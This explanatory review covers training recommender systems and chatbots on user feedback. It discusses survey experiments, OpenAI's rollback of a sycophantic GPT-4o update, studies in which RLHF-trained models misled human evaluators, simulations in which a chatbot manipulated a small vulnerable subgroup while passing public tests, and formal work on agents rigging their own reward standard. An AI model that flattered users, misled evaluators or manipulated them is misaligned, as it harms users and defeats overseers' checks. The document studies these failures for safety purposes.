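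Two companies have since published large field experiments. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. Meta weights the answers to correct for non-response and uses a model's predictions of them to promote or demote videos. When the model predicted a match, viewers agreed 63% of the time, compared with 48% for Meta's earlier rules. The Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of views and gets an answer to fewer than 2% of those, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. In two parts of Kuaishou's service, Li, He and colleagues tested a ranking model trained partly on these answers (*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, 2026).

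| Experiment | Favourable answers | Unfavourable answers | Engagement | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels, over 10 million users | +5.4% | −6.84% | +5.2% (total engagement) | Improved, no figure |
| Kuaishou, first setting, 7 days | +0.93% | −0.65% | +0.56% (watch time) | +0.042% |
| Kuaishou, second setting, 7 days | +0.53% | −1.13% | +0.46% (watch time) | +0.043% |

The survey results are weaker evidence than they look, because non-response can bias a comparison even when a company assigns users to the two systems at random. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) makes this point about optional surveys in general. In Kuaishou's experiment, people appear to have given positive or negative answers 1.6% to 1.7% more often. If satisfied viewers had sent all the extra replies in the YouTube example, the favourable share would have risen by about 0.5% and the unfavourable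 share would have fallen by 1.6%, with no change in satisfaction. These shifts are roughly the size of Kuaishou's effects.

Retention doesn't have this problem, since a platform can observe whether each user returns. But the published gains are tiny. TikTok reported a 0.01% increase from improving the design of its survey model. People may also return out of habit, so better retention doesn't prove that they are more satisfied.

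A week may also be too short to show whether the effect is positive or negative. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watchtime was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months. When Facebook removed some quality measures from one group's ranking, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. A platform that uses survey answers to forecast retention needs evidence that the two remain linked over such periods, as with the surrogate index.

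### Stated preferences and engagement

A platform has little reason to predict survey answers if people already engage most with what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking put first and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Participants had to rate every tweet, so the results don't depend on which tweets they felt like rating, although they had volunteered for the study.

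Overall, participants rated the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets. For political tweets, they rated Twitter's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. The selected tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

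The team then simulated a feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement-based feed. But partisan content fell mainly because the feed showed fewer tweets by political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. When the team broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing more content from the reader's own side.

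Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. They also used people's real answers. A platform would have to rely on predictions, so its feed would match stated preferences less closely. No one used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been more satisfied with it or kept coming back.

A later study of young adults, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), found a wider gap. The news feeds participants put together for themselves overlapped less with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly generated feeds did. Participants also said they wanted to see politically diverse views, and their feeds showed no sign of becoming echo chambers. The risk that Milli and colleagues identified may therefore depend on what content a platform can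 show and how it asks people what they want.

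## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when the ratings themselves mislead

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. In OpenAI's summarisation project, fresh ratings exposed the failure because people's ratings fell while the reward model's scores rose. With GPT-4o, users' ratings seem to have favoured the worse model, so even a perfect predictor of those ratings would have favoured it.

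### The release and the rollback

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with several reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

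Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had chatted with the model said it felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the impressions of a few testers and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

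The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It was more careful about causes in a fuller account three days later.

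| Subject | What OpenAI reported as fact | What it thought likely or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | The update added them as a reward | They probably amplified the shift towards agreeable replies |
| Main reward signal | – | The changes together weakened its influence, which had kept sycophancy in check |
| Memory | It made sycophancy worse in some cases | No evidence that it does so broadly |
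| The changes as a group | Each had looked beneficial on its own | Together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy |

OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted its reward signals or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 points lower than a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.2 points to the flattering reply's score. With any one change, the flattering reply still scores 0.3 points lower, so training discourages flattery. With all three, it scores 0.1 points higher, so training encourages flattery even though the main signal's own weight hasn't changed.

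OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The article also cites four employees who said that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the restored version was also sycophantic. If so, the earlier mix of rewards had not fully controlled sycophancy either.

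### Why more ratings would have confirmed the error

As with the survey replies in the previous section, collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. Suppose users pick the new model's reply 55% of the time on the spot, but would pick it only 45% of the time if they could see the consequences of following its advice. With 400 comparisons, chance typically moves the result by 2.5 percentage points, so a careful developer might still doubt that users prefer the new model. With 40,000, chance typically moves it by only 0.25 points, and the developer will be almost certain, wrongly, that the new model is better for users.

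Held-out ratings contain the same bias toward flattery as the training ratings, so a reward model that predicts extra approval for flattery will look calibrated against them. Correcting for non-response, as video platforms do with their surveys, would not help if the users who never rate responses also like flattery.

OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Thumbs ratings were also a source of reward in training, so the tests could not check that reward independently. To find the error, OpenAI needed a different kind of evidence, such as judgments from people the model was not flattering.

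### How people rate flattering replies

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both the extra approval and the harm. They first tested 11 AI models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply or chatbot, in points on seven-point scales.

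| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the response | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic source, by about 13% in the first and third experiments. Usage data could therefore favour flattery as much as ratings do. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgment.

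Ratings in the live chat had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, judging from the margin of error. At that spread, a randomly chosen participant who used the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than one who used the other chatbot about 59% of the time. The best policy in the Chatbot Arena experiment would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The settings differ a good deal, but flattery could plausibly outweigh a real difference in quality.

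The study had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the gap may therefore come from people's dislike of criticism. Only the imagined disputes included an outside verdict that the participant was wrong, so some participants in the live chats may have been right to feel more confident.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal value judgments or decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless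 replies also sometimes scored the riskier of two replies higher. The user ratings show only a correlation, since people who seek this kind of help may also be more likely to press thumbs-up.

### Training on approval

Training could also make a model better at winning undeserved approval, even if people's taste for flattery is fixed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers. The models either chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for their choice, or wrote programs. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program.

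| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, model trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy automatic tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change doesn't come from a different mix of questions. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so the change doesn't come from less effort either.

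By the usual test for a reward model, agreement with human verdicts, the programming reward was nearly as good as another human rater. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people. The correlation between human verdicts and actual correctness was 0.49.

A later reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code for the reading task cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, so the policy could not learn to answer them correctly. The reward model could not judge whether answers were correct because it never saw the text at all. In the one setting they reran, they restored the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy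 rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers cut long texts. They had withheld the source text from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands for the models tested. It shows what can happen when the reward can't detect errors, but how often this happens in well-run training is still unknown.

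In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They tested four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking help, advice on risky choices and political questions. The simulated users tended to reward harmful replies, such as support for a habit the user wanted to continue. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot had shown almost none in most settings.

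In the therapy setting, the team also tested what happened when only some users rewarded harmful replies. Even when those users were 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to behave badly with them and normally with everyone else. This is easy to miss in an average. If harmful replies raised approval among those users from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with those users. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the chatbot trained in the 2% case and the original model.

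The simulation was built to reward harm, so it can't show how common such feedback is among real users, only that a small minority can be enough.

### When a system can influence its own standard

In the GPT-4o case, users may simply have liked flattery from the start. A harder problem arises when a system's behaviour changes what its raters will say they want. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal condition for this. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it. A learning process gives the probability of each possible reward function R, given the history h of everything the agent has done and observed:

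P(R | h)

The process is riggable if the agent can change, on average, which reward function it will learn by choosing a different policy. In symbols, the process is unriggable only if

sum over h of P(h | policy) × (average reward function given h)

is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot talks to raters for a trial period, and the raters then choose whether to judge its later work on being frank or on being agreeable. It can score 4 points under the frank standard and 10 under the agreeable one, because being agreeable is easier.

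| Behaviour in the trial | Raters choose frank | Raters choose agreeable | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 |
| Flattering | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8 |

The process is riggable because the chatbot's behaviour changes the chance that each standard applies. A chatbot that maximises its expected points will flatter, even if flattery loses it 1 point under both standards, since 7.8 is still more than 5.8. In that case, to make the easier standard more likely, it gives up a point whichever standard applies. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to such sacrifices once its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

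A riggable process can also discourage learning. In a small simulation, an agent could ask its parents whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. Until it asked, each career was worth half its points. When both parents would always answer "doctor", the agent learned to become a banker without asking.

Being unriggable isn't quite enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable, yet the agent will reverse the reward because losing is easier.

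The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable:

P(R | h) = sum over possible worlds of P(R | world) × P(world | h)

In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function is a fact about the world that the agent's actions can reveal but can't change. Such a process is always unriggable, and the two properties are equivalent on average if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

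Any learning process can meet the condition by using the answer that people would have given if the agent had not influenced them. In the chatbot example, the developer could take the standard from similar people who never used the chatbot, of whom 70% would choose frank. With the 1-point deduction, flattery scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8 points and plain behaviour scores 5.8, so flattery no longer scores higher.

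The drawback is that the developer must settle much of the process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People who have never used a chatbot may also have poorly informed views about it, and they become rarer as chatbot use spreads. The condition also doesn't guarantee a good standard, since a fixed rule that always rewards flattery is uninfluenceable.

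Cheng and colleagues found that flattery can change people's view of a dispute before they rate the advice. A developer who retrains on such ratings risks treating the model's influence on users as evidence about them. OpenAI's account doesn't show that GPT-4o changed what its users wanted, or that it planned to.

### Remedies

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, improve its other tests, let volunteers try some models early and explain updates more fully.

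Delayed ratings give people time to see how advice turned out. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and these users frequently expressed regret, sometimes immediately. In about 50 other cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality, and most expressed continued belief. Delayed ratings would probably reveal many of the problems in the first group but miss most of those in the second. The researchers could detect regret only within the same conversation, so they may have missed people who changed their minds later. The model can also influence delayed ratings, because it has had time to affect the rater's beliefs. No study in this section trained a model on delayed ratings.

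Expert testers were right to warn about GPT-4o, but this is one case, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers raise false alarms. Suppose 5 in 100 updates are harmful, and testers flag 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the rest. They will flag 23 updates, of which only 4 are harmful. Blocking every flagged update would hold up 19 harmless ones. A better rule would be to block a flagged update only until a targeted test is complete. For GPT-4o, OpenAI could have checked how often the old and new models sided with people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Experts can also miss errors, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, and may never see a problem that affects 2% of users.

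**Assisted raters** get evidence or tools that help them check an answer. The reanalysis of Wen and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports this approach, since accuracy rose far more when the policy and the reward model could see the full text. But the reanalysis restored the text to both at once, so it can't show how much the better-informed reward contributed, and it didn't test assistance for people. Assistance is also harder for personal advice, where there may be no source to check. Raters outside the conversation could help there because they have less reason to enjoy the flattery. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about paid raters that would let it target them individually.

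**Filters and safety training** had mixed results in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced bad behaviour, but in the booking setting it led to subtler bad behaviour that was harder to detect. Even when standard safety data made up 75% of the training mix, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on the public tests. Sycophancy tests should therefore include prompts like those used in training, with separate results for users who may be vulnerable.

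User feedback is still worth collecting. It costs little, covers situations that developers didn't think to test, and comes from the people the product is meant to serve. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped reveal the April update's problems within two days of its full release. Developers can investigate thumbs-downs without using thumbs-ups as a reward in training.
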